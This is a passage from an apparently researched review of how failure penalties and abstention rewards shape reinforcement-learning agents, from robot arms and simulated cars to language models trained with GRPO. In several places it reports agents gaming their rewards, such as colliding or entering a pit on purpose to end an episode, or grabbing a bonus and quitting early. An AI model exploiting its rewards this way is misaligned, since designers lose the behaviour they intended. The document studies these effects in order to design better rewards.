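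The table also shows why a larger collision penalty is a poor way to make the arm keep its distance from the pillars. Passing one millimetre outside a pillar incurs no penalty, however large the penalty for a collision is, and the step cost favours the shortest path. Penalising the arm for coming close gave it a reason to leave a margin in every run.

That margin made the path about 19% longer, and at the end of training the arm reached 93.5% of its goals, compared with 99.0% without the extra penalties. The missed goals were mostly at the far edge of the goal area. But with the pillars at their original width, the arm no longer hit them, while the other policies still did in 4.0% of episodes.

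### Experiments where penalties helped

*Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) varied the collision penalty for simulated pedestrians. The pedestrians reached their destinations most reliably with a penalty of about 0.05, and less reliably with larger or smaller ones. This comparison isolates the effect of the penalty's size and supports the idea that a moderate penalty can work best. It doesn't show that the less successful pedestrians were timid, because a pedestrian can miss its destination by standing still, getting stuck in a crowd or taking too long a detour. The best penalty also depends on the other rewards, so 0.05 can't serve as a general recommendation.

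When an agent can't avoid risk by doing nothing, a large penalty may simply help it learn. *ModelicaGym* (2019) tested three penalties in cart-pole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and the pole falls if the agent does nothing. The agent earned a reward for each step of balancing, and a fall cancelled the reward from 50, 100 or 200 steps. The largest penalty gave the best results. With the smaller ones, training was slower and performance sometimes dropped.

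Penalties can also help an agent that is already competent. *MindDrive* (2025) trained a driving model first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with penalties for colliding, running red lights, leaving the route and ignoring stop signs. Adding these penalties one after another raised the success rate above that of imitation alone. The penalty for leaving the route gave a better balance between decisiveness and caution, although the researchers thought restricting exploration limited further gains.

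The model had already learned to drive in the imitation stage when the penalties began, so early failures were less likely to teach it to stand still. The arm that learned from successful movements in the button-press study had the same advantage. *MindDrive* compared different sets of penalties but did not vary the size of any one penalty, so a much larger collision penalty might still have made the car too cautious.

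### Designers' remarks about timid robots

Robot designers often report timidity without measuring its cause. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to follow speed commands across stepping stones and narrow beams. They observed that policies trained from scratch tended to stop in front of such obstacles to avoid falling, so they added a reward for moving forward at 0.3 to 1.5 times the commanded speed. The wide range lets the robot slow down to cross an obstacle without losing the reward.

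The robot's stopping may have been a sensible response to its original rewards. Under the weights Chen and colleagues give, a robot that stands upright and has no command to turn earns about 3.1 per step. Following the commanded speed raises this to 5.1, and the extra reward raises it to 6.6. If a fall means losing all later rewards, trying to cross is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above about 61% without the extra reward, or 47% with it. These figures leave out movement penalties and the partial credit that a stationary robot may get for its speed. Chen and colleagues did not change any failure penalty, so we can't tell from their observation what such a penalty does.

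*Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a similar precaution, rewarding a small car for moving and turning so that it doesn't freeze while trying to leave a narrow dead end. The car also gains 500 for escaping and loses 100 for a minor collision or 500 for a crash. If a crash were the only alternative to escaping and standing still earned nothing, the break-even probability of escaping would be 50%. The researchers describe the movement reward as a design choice and don't compare it with training without that reward.

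These remarks resemble Hudák and colleagues' warning that failure penalties make policies too conservative. They are useful evidence that designers encounter timid robots, but they don't establish the cause. A robot that stops may be following its rewards correctly, it may have failed too often early in training, or its network may confuse safe and dangerous states. Telling these causes apart requires an experiment that changes one of them at a time.

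### Agents that end the episode early

Too small a penalty can cause the opposite failure. In *Imagined Potential Games*, agents with a small collision penalty chose to collide because that ended a series of negative rewards. The problem was serious in the hallway, where an agent often had to lose reward by backing up to let another pass. In the lava grid of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, small penalties also led to policies that ended episodes early.

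In Hao's preliminary runs, any collision ended the episode, and policies trained without the penalty for coming close collided in 100% of training episodes. Hao later let the arm pass through collisions instead.

The rewards may explain the collapse. An untrained arm rarely reaches the goal, so it mainly experiences collisions and timeouts. With the default settings, wandering 0.3 metres from the goal until time runs out brings a total penalty of about 22, while hitting a pillar brings a penalty of 0.2 plus the penalties for the few steps before it. Colliding early therefore scores much better than wandering, and once the arm always does so, it gets no chance to discover the route around the pillars. Hao regarded the collapse as a failure to learn. A robot that rarely succeeds early in training can learn either to wait or to crash, depending on which is penalised less.

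This kind of failure can be hard to see from the final behaviour alone. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, includes a grid with a goal eight steps from the start and a pit four steps away. When a student changes the reward for entering a pit to +5, the trained agent goes there and appears to have correctly exploited a badly chosen reward.

The grid is small enough to check this with value iteration, which calculates the best policy from the task's known rules. The best policy still goes to the goal, for a return of 6.38, compared with about 4.0 for going to the pit. Going to the pit is better only when its reward exceeds 7.774. With the pit's reward at +5, the agent reaches the pit so early in each episode that it rarely learns what the goal is worth.

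The same check can identify a timid policy. In the robot example, waiting is a learning failure at G = 40 and F = 30, because trying is worth 12. At F = 100, trying is worth −16, so waiting is the best policy and more training won't change it. In tasks too large for value iteration, a designer can train a second agent from successful demonstrations and score both agents with the same rewards. If the second agent earns more, the first has failed to learn. If the second earns less, the result is inconclusive because the demonstrations may have been poor.

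## Penalties and abstention in language models

A language model trained on mathematics problems or factual questions usually gets a single reward after a program or another model checks its answer. The goal is a correct answer, but the model can avoid giving a wrong one by replying "I don't know". The designer must therefore decide how much to penalise an error and what reward to give an abstention. However, the usual training method can cancel part of the effect of these choices.

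### Comparing answers within a group

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model generates several answers to the same prompt and a grader gives each a reward r. The algorithm then calculates

advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It uses the other answers in the group as the baseline, so it has no value network.

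Suppose two of eight answers are right.

| Reward for right, wrong | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, −1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, −9 | −6.5 | 4.33 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

All three rewards produce the same update, because normalisation cancels both constant shifts and changes of scale. So punishing errors has no effect when every answer is either right or wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). With that variant, changing the rewards from 0/1 to −1/+1 doubles every advantage, so the updates are larger but point in the same direction.

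A penalty for errors can change what the model learns to do only if a third outcome, such as abstaining, earns a different reward. A group with one abstention and one error produces no update if both earn the same reward, but it makes abstaining more likely if the error earns −1 and the abstention earns 0.

### Answering only above a stated confidence

Many tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests encourage models to make things up. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth could give some credit for admitting uncertainty.

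They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. This is the break-even formula with a goal reward of 1 and a failure penalty of t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% target, which doesn't match its own formula.)

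How cautious a model should be depends on the target, so a model that suits a strict test will do worse on a lenient one unless the target is stated. If it is stated, a single model can in principle adjust its caution and be the best at every target.

The designer can also reward abstention instead of penalising errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that an error penalty of L is equivalent to a reward of L/(1 + L) for abstaining and 0 for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trains with a third version, in which, for a target t, a right answer scores 1 − t, an error scores −t and abstaining scores 0. The best choice on any one question is the same in all three versions. When training mixes several targets without dividing by the standard deviation, the third version keeps the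 strictest questions from dominating the updates, because an error scores −0.5 at a target of 50% and −0.9 at a target of 90%, instead of −1 and −9.

Models that haven't been trained on such rules follow them only partly. The 2026 paper tested four leading models from late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions, with the scoring rule written into each prompt. The models abstained more often as the target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90%, all four still answered too often. Their average scores were negative, so a model that never answered would have scored higher. Asking each model twice, and abstaining if its two answers disagreed, raised the scores.

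### What three-valued rewards do in training

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. These rewards set the break-even confidence at 50%. They also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which move it to 25% and 75%. The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, answering questions from CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents. A few of the shares were calculated from the others by subtraction.

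| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Right 1, anything else −1 | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Three values, abstaining −0.5 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| Three values, abstaining 0 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| Three values, abstaining 0.5 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Compared with the two-valued reward, the standard three-valued reward halved the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than four percentage points. The model still answered more questions correctly than before training, so the penalty didn't make it stop answering questions.

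Raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 lost more correct answers. The share of questions the model answered fell by 9.7 percentage points, and correct answers made up 6.1 of those points, or about 63%. This is roughly what would be expected under these rewards, because the change raises the threshold for answering from a 50% chance of being right to 75%, and 63% falls between the two.

Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best abstention reward. But their main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which matches the training reward that gives 0 for abstaining. If the final test also gave half a point for an abstention, the model trained with an abstention reward of 0.5 would score about 52, compared with 49 for the standard version.

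The same reward can make a model abstain too often if the grader is poor. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged the answers with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained about 96% of the time and got almost nothing right. One likely reason is that a crude check rejects correct answers with unexpected wording. If a model is right 60% of the time and the grader accepts 70% of its right answers, its measured success rate is 42%, which is below the break-even point for answering.

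### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much more caution with the same three-valued reward. They trained models on NaturalQuestions, a set of short factual questions, which the models had to answer from memory. The last column of the table gives the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is 100 times the average reward.

| Model and training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
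|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, only a prompt | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama, right 1, anything else 0 | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| Llama, three values | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen, only a prompt | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen, right 1, anything else 0 | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen, three values | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
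| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

With the three-valued reward, both models answered fewer questions correctly than before training. The last column helps to separate the two causes of caution. The Qwen model abstained 83% of the time but scored higher under the three-valued reward than any other version of Qwen in the table, so these results show no sign that its training failed. It could answer few of the questions correctly, and the reward favored abstaining on the rest. The Llama model scored lower under this reward than KARL's version of Llama, so its training had stopped short of a better policy.

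Gao and colleagues trace the problem to groups that contain only errors and abstentions, where abstaining always has a positive advantage. Early in training, these groups outnumber those that contain abstentions and right answers, where abstaining usually has a negative advantage. The model may then learn to abstain in general, even on questions it could have learned to answer. Once it abstains on everything, all the rewards in a group are equal and learning stops. In their runs with the smallest batch size, 64, the model quickly reached 100% abstention.

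In KARL, the reward for abstaining depends on the other answers in the group. An error earns −1, while an abstention earns −1 if at least one answer in the group is right and 1 if none is. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use a plain 0/1 reward instead, so that groups containing only errors and abstentions produce no update. The second stage uses KARL's reward for every question.

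The first stage needs both kinds of question. Without the questions that had 0/1 rewards, the Llama model got only 36.0% right and abstained on 50.0%. When the first stage used only 0/1 rewards, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage couldn't restore abstention, because the model never abstained and so could not be rewarded for it.

KARL also lowers the confidence needed for answering to be better than abstaining. If the seven other members of a group all attempt the question, an eighth attempt has a higher expected reward before normalisation than an abstention when its chance of being right is above about 20%. Under the ordinary three-valued reward, the threshold is 50%. Some of the extra answers therefore come from this lower threshold rather than from avoiding the trap.

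*TIAR* (2026) also adjusts the abstention reward, setting it to 1 − 2p, where p is the estimated probability that the model gets the question right. Abstaining therefore earns between 1, when the model has no chance of being right, and −1, when it is certain to be right. An attempt has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so the model should still abstain when p is below 50%, but the difference in reward between the right choice and the wrong one is twice what it would be if abstaining earned 0.

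### How normalisation can erase the penalty

Suppose the designer wants answers only above 90% confidence and sets the error penalty at 9. In a group of eight replies, seven are abstentions and one is an answer. The answer's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. The penalty is nine times as large as the reward for a right answer, but the group's standard deviation is also nine times as large when the answer is wrong, so the two updates have the same size. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, training then pushes it towards answering, although the designer wanted it to abstain.

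*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this result for any group size. When answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1 and the threshold moves to 50%. When answers are more common, the chosen penalty has more influence and pushes the model back towards abstaining. On questions between the two thresholds, the model therefore settles at an answering rate that depends on the group size instead of the penalty size.

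An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) agrees with this analysis. The researchers trained models to follow a range of confidence targets. When they divided by the standard deviation, the models abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the target was. The researchers therefore left the division out. Leaving it out did not consistently help or harm the models' ability to answer.

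Normalisation can make a model abstain too much early in training, because even a tiny error penalty has its full effect in groups without a right answer. Later, when the model rarely answers, normalisation can instead make a large penalty too weak. A designer who changes the penalty and sees no change in behaviour should check the normalisation before concluding that penalties don't matter.

### Answers that run out of room

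Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually set a maximum number of tokens per answer during training. An answer that reaches the limit is cut off, often before the model has given its result, and developers usually treat it as a failure. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely copied training system, argues that this can penalize sound reasoning just for being long, and that the resulting noise can seriously disrupt training.

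DAPO has two remedies. The first leaves truncated answers out of the update, which removes the noise but gives the model no direct reason to finish in time. The second is a penalty that begins before the limit and grows with length. *ConRub-Med* (2026) gives the formula with a limit of M tokens and a buffer of B tokens:

- no penalty up to M − B tokens,
- a penalty of (length − (M − B))/B within the buffer,
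- a penalty of 1 beyond the limit.

Later systems keep the formula and change the numbers.

| System | Penalty begins | Reaches its maximum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConRub-Med | 6,144 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 1 |
| *ReSPO* (2026) | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 1 |
| *ReToolSQL* (2026) | 6,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 0.5 |

*ReSPO* gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Once an answer has entered the buffer, generating another 2,048 tokens lowers the reward by 0.5, so this further reasoning is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 25 percentage points.

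Rewards of 0/1 and −1/+1 are no longer interchangeable once the length penalty is added. With −1/+1 rewards, a right answer at the length limit scores 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer, but with 0/1 rewards and the same penalty, both score 0. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) therefore halves the penalty when it adapts DAPO's rule to 0/1 rewards.

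The length penalty can also train a model to stop early on hard questions. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, four of them short and four at the length limit. All eight get the same reward for correctness, so the length penalty determines the whole update. After normalisation, the short answers have an advantage of 1 and the long ones −1, whether the maximum penalty is 1 or 0.01. If the question needs a long answer, the update makes the model less likely to find it.

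A designer can encourage brevity without a separate length penalty. *SIRI* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer within the length limit and 0 for everything else, so a group of answers with no right one produces no update. Only groups in which a shorter answer succeeded push the model to be brief.

A designer can also make giving no answer the worst outcome. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) trains on problems where the model must put its final answer in a marked box. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one −2. Like a truncation penalty that is larger than the failure penalty, this makes even a hopeless guess better than no answer. That suits a mathematics exercise, where a wrong guess does no harm, but would be a poor rule for medical advice.

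### Penalising particular actions

*RLVP*, by Bojie Li and Noah Shi, concerns agents that act in the world over many steps, for example by phoning a bank for a customer. Such an agent can succeed by doing something unacceptable, such as calling someone who has asked it not to. The method keeps the reward for success and adds penalties for unacceptable actions that a program can recognise. An agent can't learn to avoid these actions from a reward for the outcome alone, because they don't determine whether the task succeeds.

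After each action, fixed rules assign a penalty for a forbidden move or a credit for a required one, such as checking a precondition. The algorithm applies these penalties and credits to the tokens of that action. It normalises them separately from the outcome reward, so that neither dominates, then combines the two. Training also includes a few scripted demonstrations of good behaviour, and the penalties and credits fade out once the agent reliably follows the rules.

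These penalties can help when every attempt in a group fails. The outcome reward then produces no update, but the agent can still learn from the penalties because some attempts have broken more rules than others. But learning from penalties alone can lead the agent into what Li and Shi call the inaction trap.

The earlier example of this trap, in which task success fell to zero on every seed, came from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that proved theorems in Lean, a proof-checking language. The model lost reward for each proof step that caused an error. When Li and Shi added a credit for good steps, success still collapsed on two of three seeds, while the third reached full success.

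Li and Shi then tested penalties combined with an outcome reward on TerminalBench, where an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a real computer system. They penalized destructive commands, such as ones that delete a database. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with five seeds.

| Result on TerminalBench | With penalties | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.097 | 0.122 |
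| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 13 | About 4 |

The agent with penalties committed less than a fifth as many violations and took about three times as many productive actions, so it had not become passive. The difference in success rate was well within the variation between seeds. But both agents failed about nine times in ten, so the test could hardly have shown whether penalties would make a more capable agent succeed less often. Li and Shi acknowledge this limitation.

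They give four rules for designing such penalties:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can check, and never a lack of progress, because an agent that takes no steps takes no unproductive ones.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that the agent should take instead.
4. Make sure that the agent sometimes takes the right action early in training, and that it can't earn the credit by a trick.

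A further experiment illustrates the last rule. In a customer-service task, Li and Shi replaced the fixed rules with the model's own judgement of whether it had broken them. This judge caught every violation, but about 6% of the violations it flagged were false. With the judge, the agent never completed the task and committed 0.94 violations per episode, compared with an average success rate of 0.33 and 0.38 violations per episode with the fixed rules. The 0.33 average is a weak result, because the reported spread over three seeds is what one complete success and two complete failures would produce.

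Li and Shi conclude that collapse into inaction is a "wiring error", not an inherent result of penalties. The TerminalBench agents, which kept acting despite penalties, support this. But penalties can still cause collapse when their rules don't match the task. On a benchmark of airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before a risky action led the agent to stop taking those actions and collapse within a few rounds of training. Rules based on the airline's procedures prevented the collapse, but on average the agent did no better than with the outcome reward alone.

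The conclusion also covers only penalties for harms that an agent can usually avoid while still finishing its task, such as deleting a database or walking through a flower bed. An agent can be sure of avoiding a wrong answer, or a fall into the pit, only by not trying. Hudák and colleagues' warning concerns penalties for failing the task itself, so the results don't contradict it.

Li works for Pine AI, which builds agents that make phone calls and handle customer service, so he has a commercial interest in the method. The experiments used models of at most 30 billion parameters on tasks that stood in for that work, and Li and Shi leave testing on live calls to future work. A coding agent, Claude Code, ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Li and Shi's direction.

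## Discouraging failure without a fixed penalty

The right size for a fixed failure penalty depends on the goal reward, the value of waiting and how skilled the agent already is. Researchers have tried several ways to discourage failure without choosing such a number in advance.

### Limiting how often the agent fails

A designer may find it easier to say how often an agent may fail than how much each failure should cost. Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average return among those whose failure rate is at most a chosen limit d. The usual method combines the two aims in one expression, the Lagrangian:

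L = average return − λ × (failure rate − d).

The multiplier λ acts as a failure penalty that changes during training. The learner improves the policy for the current λ, and the algorithm then updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured failure rate − d)),

where η sets the size of the change. With η = 100 and a limit of 25%, λ rises by 15 if the robot falls into the pit in 40% of episodes, and drops by 25 if it never falls.

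The table shows the robot's best policy at G = 60 under different limits.

| Limit on falls | Best policy | Chance of arrival | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Always the direct route | 60% | 0 to 40 |
| 25% | Careful route three times in four, otherwise direct | 75% | 40 |
| 20% | Always the careful route | 80% | 40 to 90 |
| 10% | Careful route half the time, otherwise wait | 40% | 90 |
| 0% | Always wait | 0% | 90 or more |

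Lowering the limit makes the robot more reliable until the limit reaches 20%, the risk of failure on its safest route. Below 20%, the robot can meet the limit only by waiting in some episodes.

A limit of zero also causes trouble during learning. The measured failure rate can't be negative, so the multiplier can rise but never drop. An untrained robot that falls in 95% of episodes raises it by 95 in one update, past the point where even a skilled robot should stop trying. With a limit of 25%, a robot that waits lowers the multiplier again, and trying eventually becomes worthwhile.

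Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, set a disturbance limit of zero for a simulated household robot that had to carry an object to a target without disturbing other objects. They used PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO. The robot delivered the object in 30.8% of test episodes when the multiplier started at 1, and in none when it started at 15. With no limit or penalty, it succeeded in 82.7%. The starting value also affected success, so these runs don't isolate the effect of the zero limit.

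Several limits together can make an agent idle even if it can meet each one separately. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for video games to reach a goal while obeying up to five rules, such as keeping out of lava. The agents learned the task when given one rule at a time, but when given all five, they obeyed the rules and made no progress on the task.

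Roy and colleagues kept agents from staying idle by adding a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. An idle agent violates this requirement, so the multiplier on success grows until attempting the task is worthwhile. The agents then learned the task and obeyed the other five rules. They learned faster when the success multiplier also scaled the guiding reward for moving towards the goal.

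The robot can't meet a 99% requirement on either of its routes, so its multiplier would grow without end. Roy and colleagues saw a multiplier keep growing when they required an agent never to touch the ground. The errors in the value estimates exploded and performance collapsed. Scaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward always added up to 1 prevented this.

Fixed penalties were hard to tune in the same environment. Roy and colleagues tried seven sizes for each rule's penalty. With two rules, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that obeyed the rules and did the task well, but none of the 343 combinations did with three rules.

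A designer can also limit how often the agent misses the goal, as *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) does in the methods it uses for comparison. Failing and running out of time then both count as misses, so waiting is the worst choice. Suppose the robot must arrive in at least 75% of episodes and should otherwise make as few moves as possible. It takes the careful route three times in four. The multiplier on the arrival requirement acts as the goal reward, and during training it settles at about 100, where the two routes are equally good. The requirement applies only to the average, so it doesn't guarantee arrival from every starting state.

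The multiplier also tends to overshoot because it accumulates past violations, so it can still be high after the agent has become safe enough. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduced this overshoot by also responding to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and treats both earlier updates as special cases, but tests the method only in simulation. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent can still exceed the limit while the multiplier is adjusting, so a physical robot may also need a filter that blocks dangerous actions.

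### Making arrival a requirement and minimising cost

*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) removes the goal reward. Its algorithm, RC-PPO, searches for the minimum-cost policy among those that reach the goal without entering an unsafe state.

The agent starts each episode with a cost budget, and every step subtracts its cost. The state records the remaining budget and whether the agent has ever been unsafe. At each step, the algorithm takes the largest of three numbers:

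- a measure of the distance to the goal, which is zero or less at the goal,
- a positive number if the agent has ever been unsafe, and a negative one otherwise,
- the amount by which the agent has exceeded its budget, which is negative if some budget remains.

The value of an episode is the lowest level that this largest number reaches. If the value is zero or less, the agent has reached the goal safely and within budget. RC-PPO trains the policy on many budgets, then searches for the smallest one with which the agent still succeeds and uses the policy for that budget.

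Suppose the robot can choose between two safe roads of 50 and 70 moves. The smallest sufficient budget is 50, so the robot takes the shorter road. Waiting uses none of the budget, but it never reaches the goal, however large the budget is, so the robot has no reason to wait. With an ordinary goal reward G, the robot would wait whenever G was below 50.

So and colleagues compared RC-PPO with agents that earned 20 for reaching the goal and lost a multiple of the cost. Reaching the goal is worth 200 units of cost when the multiplier is 0.1, and 2 units when it is 10. The table gives results for swinging a pendulum upright with a weak motor. So and colleagues report costs only for methods that reached the goal nearly every time.

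| Method | Reached the goal | Additional cost |
|---|---|---|
| RC-PPO | 100% | 35 |
| PPO, cost × 0.1 | 100% | 98 |
| PPO, cost × 10 | 31% | – |
| SAC, cost × 0.1 | 100% | 156 |
| SAC, cost × 10 | 21% | – |

Policies rarely reached the goal when its weight was low, and were wasteful when its weight was high. RC-PPO learned to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy, which took longer but used less effort. When So and colleagues then tried PPO with goal rewards from 2 to 20,000 and a range of cost weights and penalties for being away from the goal, no combination matched RC-PPO on both cost and reliability.

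They also give an example in which, they say, no weight on cost produces the right policy. From state A, the agent can reach one goal at a cost of 10 or another at a cost of 20. From state B, it can reach a third goal at a cost of 30 or give up at no cost. The lowest-cost policy that always reaches a goal chooses the first goal from A and the third from B. The reward is 10 for the first goal and 20 for each of the others. With a weight of w on cost, the agent chooses correctly at A only when w is above 1, and at B only when w is below 2/3.

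The unequal goal rewards cause this conflict. If all three goals gave the same reward, above 30, the agent would choose correctly in both states with w = 1. When actions have deterministic effects and there is no discounting, a common goal reward is always enough if it exceeds the cost of the lowest-cost route. RC-PPO's advantage in the experiments may therefore come from easier learning. The agents it was compared with discounted their rewards, and a very large goal reward can make small differences in cost hard to detect.

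The theory behind RC-PPO also assumes that actions have fixed effects, so it doesn't cover the robot's two risky routes. When So and colleagues added strong noise to the pendulum's controls, RC-PPO's additional cost rose from 35 to 133, while that of PPO with the low cost weight rose from 98 to 150. RC-PPO's cost was still lower, but by 17 instead of 63. RC-PPO may fail to distinguish a safe policy from an unsafe one if neither can reach the goal.

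### Ending the episode without a penalty

The simplest alternative is to end the episode at failure without a penalty, as Lexpop does. The agent then loses only the reward it could still have earned. If moves also carry no penalty and waiting earns no reward, any attempt with some chance of success is better than waiting.

When failure ends an episode, the agent loses the reward it could still have earned. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars that earned one point for each per cent of the route they completed. Major infractions, such as a collision or leaving the road, ended the episode. A car that crashed after 10% of its route lost the chance to earn another 90 points, while one that crashed after 95% lost only 5.

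Collisions and running red lights also carried a penalty of 1. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty this small so that a policy early in training wouldn't score worse by driving than by staying parked. Their training routes in CARLA, one of their two driving simulators, were a kilometre long, so a car that covered more than 10 metres before crashing scored better than a parked car.

An agent with little reward left to earn can become reckless. In nuPlan, the other simulator, an episode lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route earlier. Cars trained on route progress alone drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a bonus for every step the car survived. Surviving a full episode earned 60 points, and completing the route earned 40.

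The survival bonus also rewards waiting. A car that stood still throughout would collect 60 points, while one that crashed halfway would collect about 50. Driving would be worthwhile only if the chance of finishing was above about 21%, or 60% if the crash came at the very start. In nuPlan, cars begin each episode at a human driver's speed, so they are less likely to learn to stand still.

If the remaining rewards are negative, ending the episode helps the agent, as when the robot stepped into the pit on purpose.

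### Reducing the reward for progress

For lesser infractions, Jaeger and colleagues multiply the reward instead of subtracting from it. The reward at each step is

progress × p₁ × p₂ × … − T,

where T is the small penalty for ending the episode and each factor p is 1 while the car obeys a rule and lower when it doesn't. The speeding factor, for example, falls from 1 to 0 as the car goes from the speed limit to 8 kilometres per hour above it. Coming close to a collision halves the car's reward for the next 500 simulator steps, or about 50 seconds.

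A parked car earns nothing for progress, so multiplying that reward by a lower factor doesn't reduce it. The factors also can't make driving worse than parking, because they never turn a positive reward into a negative one. If penalties were subtracted instead, a policy early in training that earned 0.1 for progress and lost 0.5 for jerky steering would do better by staying parked.

Multiplying the reward by zero can still leave a policy early in training with no incentive to drive. Jaeger and colleagues therefore keep the factor above zero for rules that such a policy can't avoid breaking. A car that exceeds all six of their comfort limits still keeps half its reward.

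Reducing an agent's reward by a fraction has no effect when that reward is already zero. The robot earns its whole reward on arrival, so halving its earnings when it falls into the pit would change nothing. Even in the driving task, a car on the wrong side of the road already has a factor of zero, so speeding there doesn't lower its reward any further.

Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with the one from Roach, an earlier driving system that adds together separate rewards for speed, position and direction. The table gives the average driving score, which multiplies route completion by a factor for each infraction. Each score is for five training runs.

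| Reward | 256 examples per update | 1,024 examples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger updates, Roach's cars didn't drive at all on many routes, because a stationary car still scored well on position and direction. CaRL's reward did worse with the smaller updates, so its advantage depends on how the designer trains the agent. The final version of CaRL scored 64, but it trained on 30 times as much data as earlier systems.

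Jaeger and colleagues also tried an additive reward that matched nuPlan's own scoring, with weights of 5 for route completion, 5 for keeping a safe distance in time from other vehicles, 4 for obeying the speed limit and 2 for comfort. A parked car can earn 11 of the 16 points, missing only those for route completion. With twice the training data, this reward raised the nuPlan score from 91.3 to 93.9 in traffic that doesn't react to the car. In preliminary runs in CARLA, it worsened performance because the cars could learn not to drive.

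### Adding the penalty after the agent has learned

A designer can also leave out the penalty until the agent can do the task, so that it learns from its early failures without losing reward for them. Earlier experiments with a gradually increasing penalty covered only early training, but Ni and colleagues measured the final policies of their household robot.

Their penalty was 15 times the increase in the total distance between the other objects and their starting positions. The robot got this amount back if it returned an object to its place. The table gives averages over five training runs, each with 45 million steps.

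| Training | Delivered the object | Delivered it without disturbing others |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.7% | 35.5% |
| Penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| Penalty after 20 million steps | 80.1% | 46.5% |

The last two versions had the same final reward and the same amount of training, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty's timing. The result is strong evidence that an early penalty can prevent an agent from learning a task it could otherwise learn. It also held when the network learned to make extra predictions during training. Success rates for those versions were between 1.4% and 30.4% with the penalty from the start, and between 79.1% and 81.3% with the later penalty.

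The robots that failed picked up the object in 94.1% of episodes, which earned a bonus, and then ended the episode within about seven steps to avoid disturbing anything.

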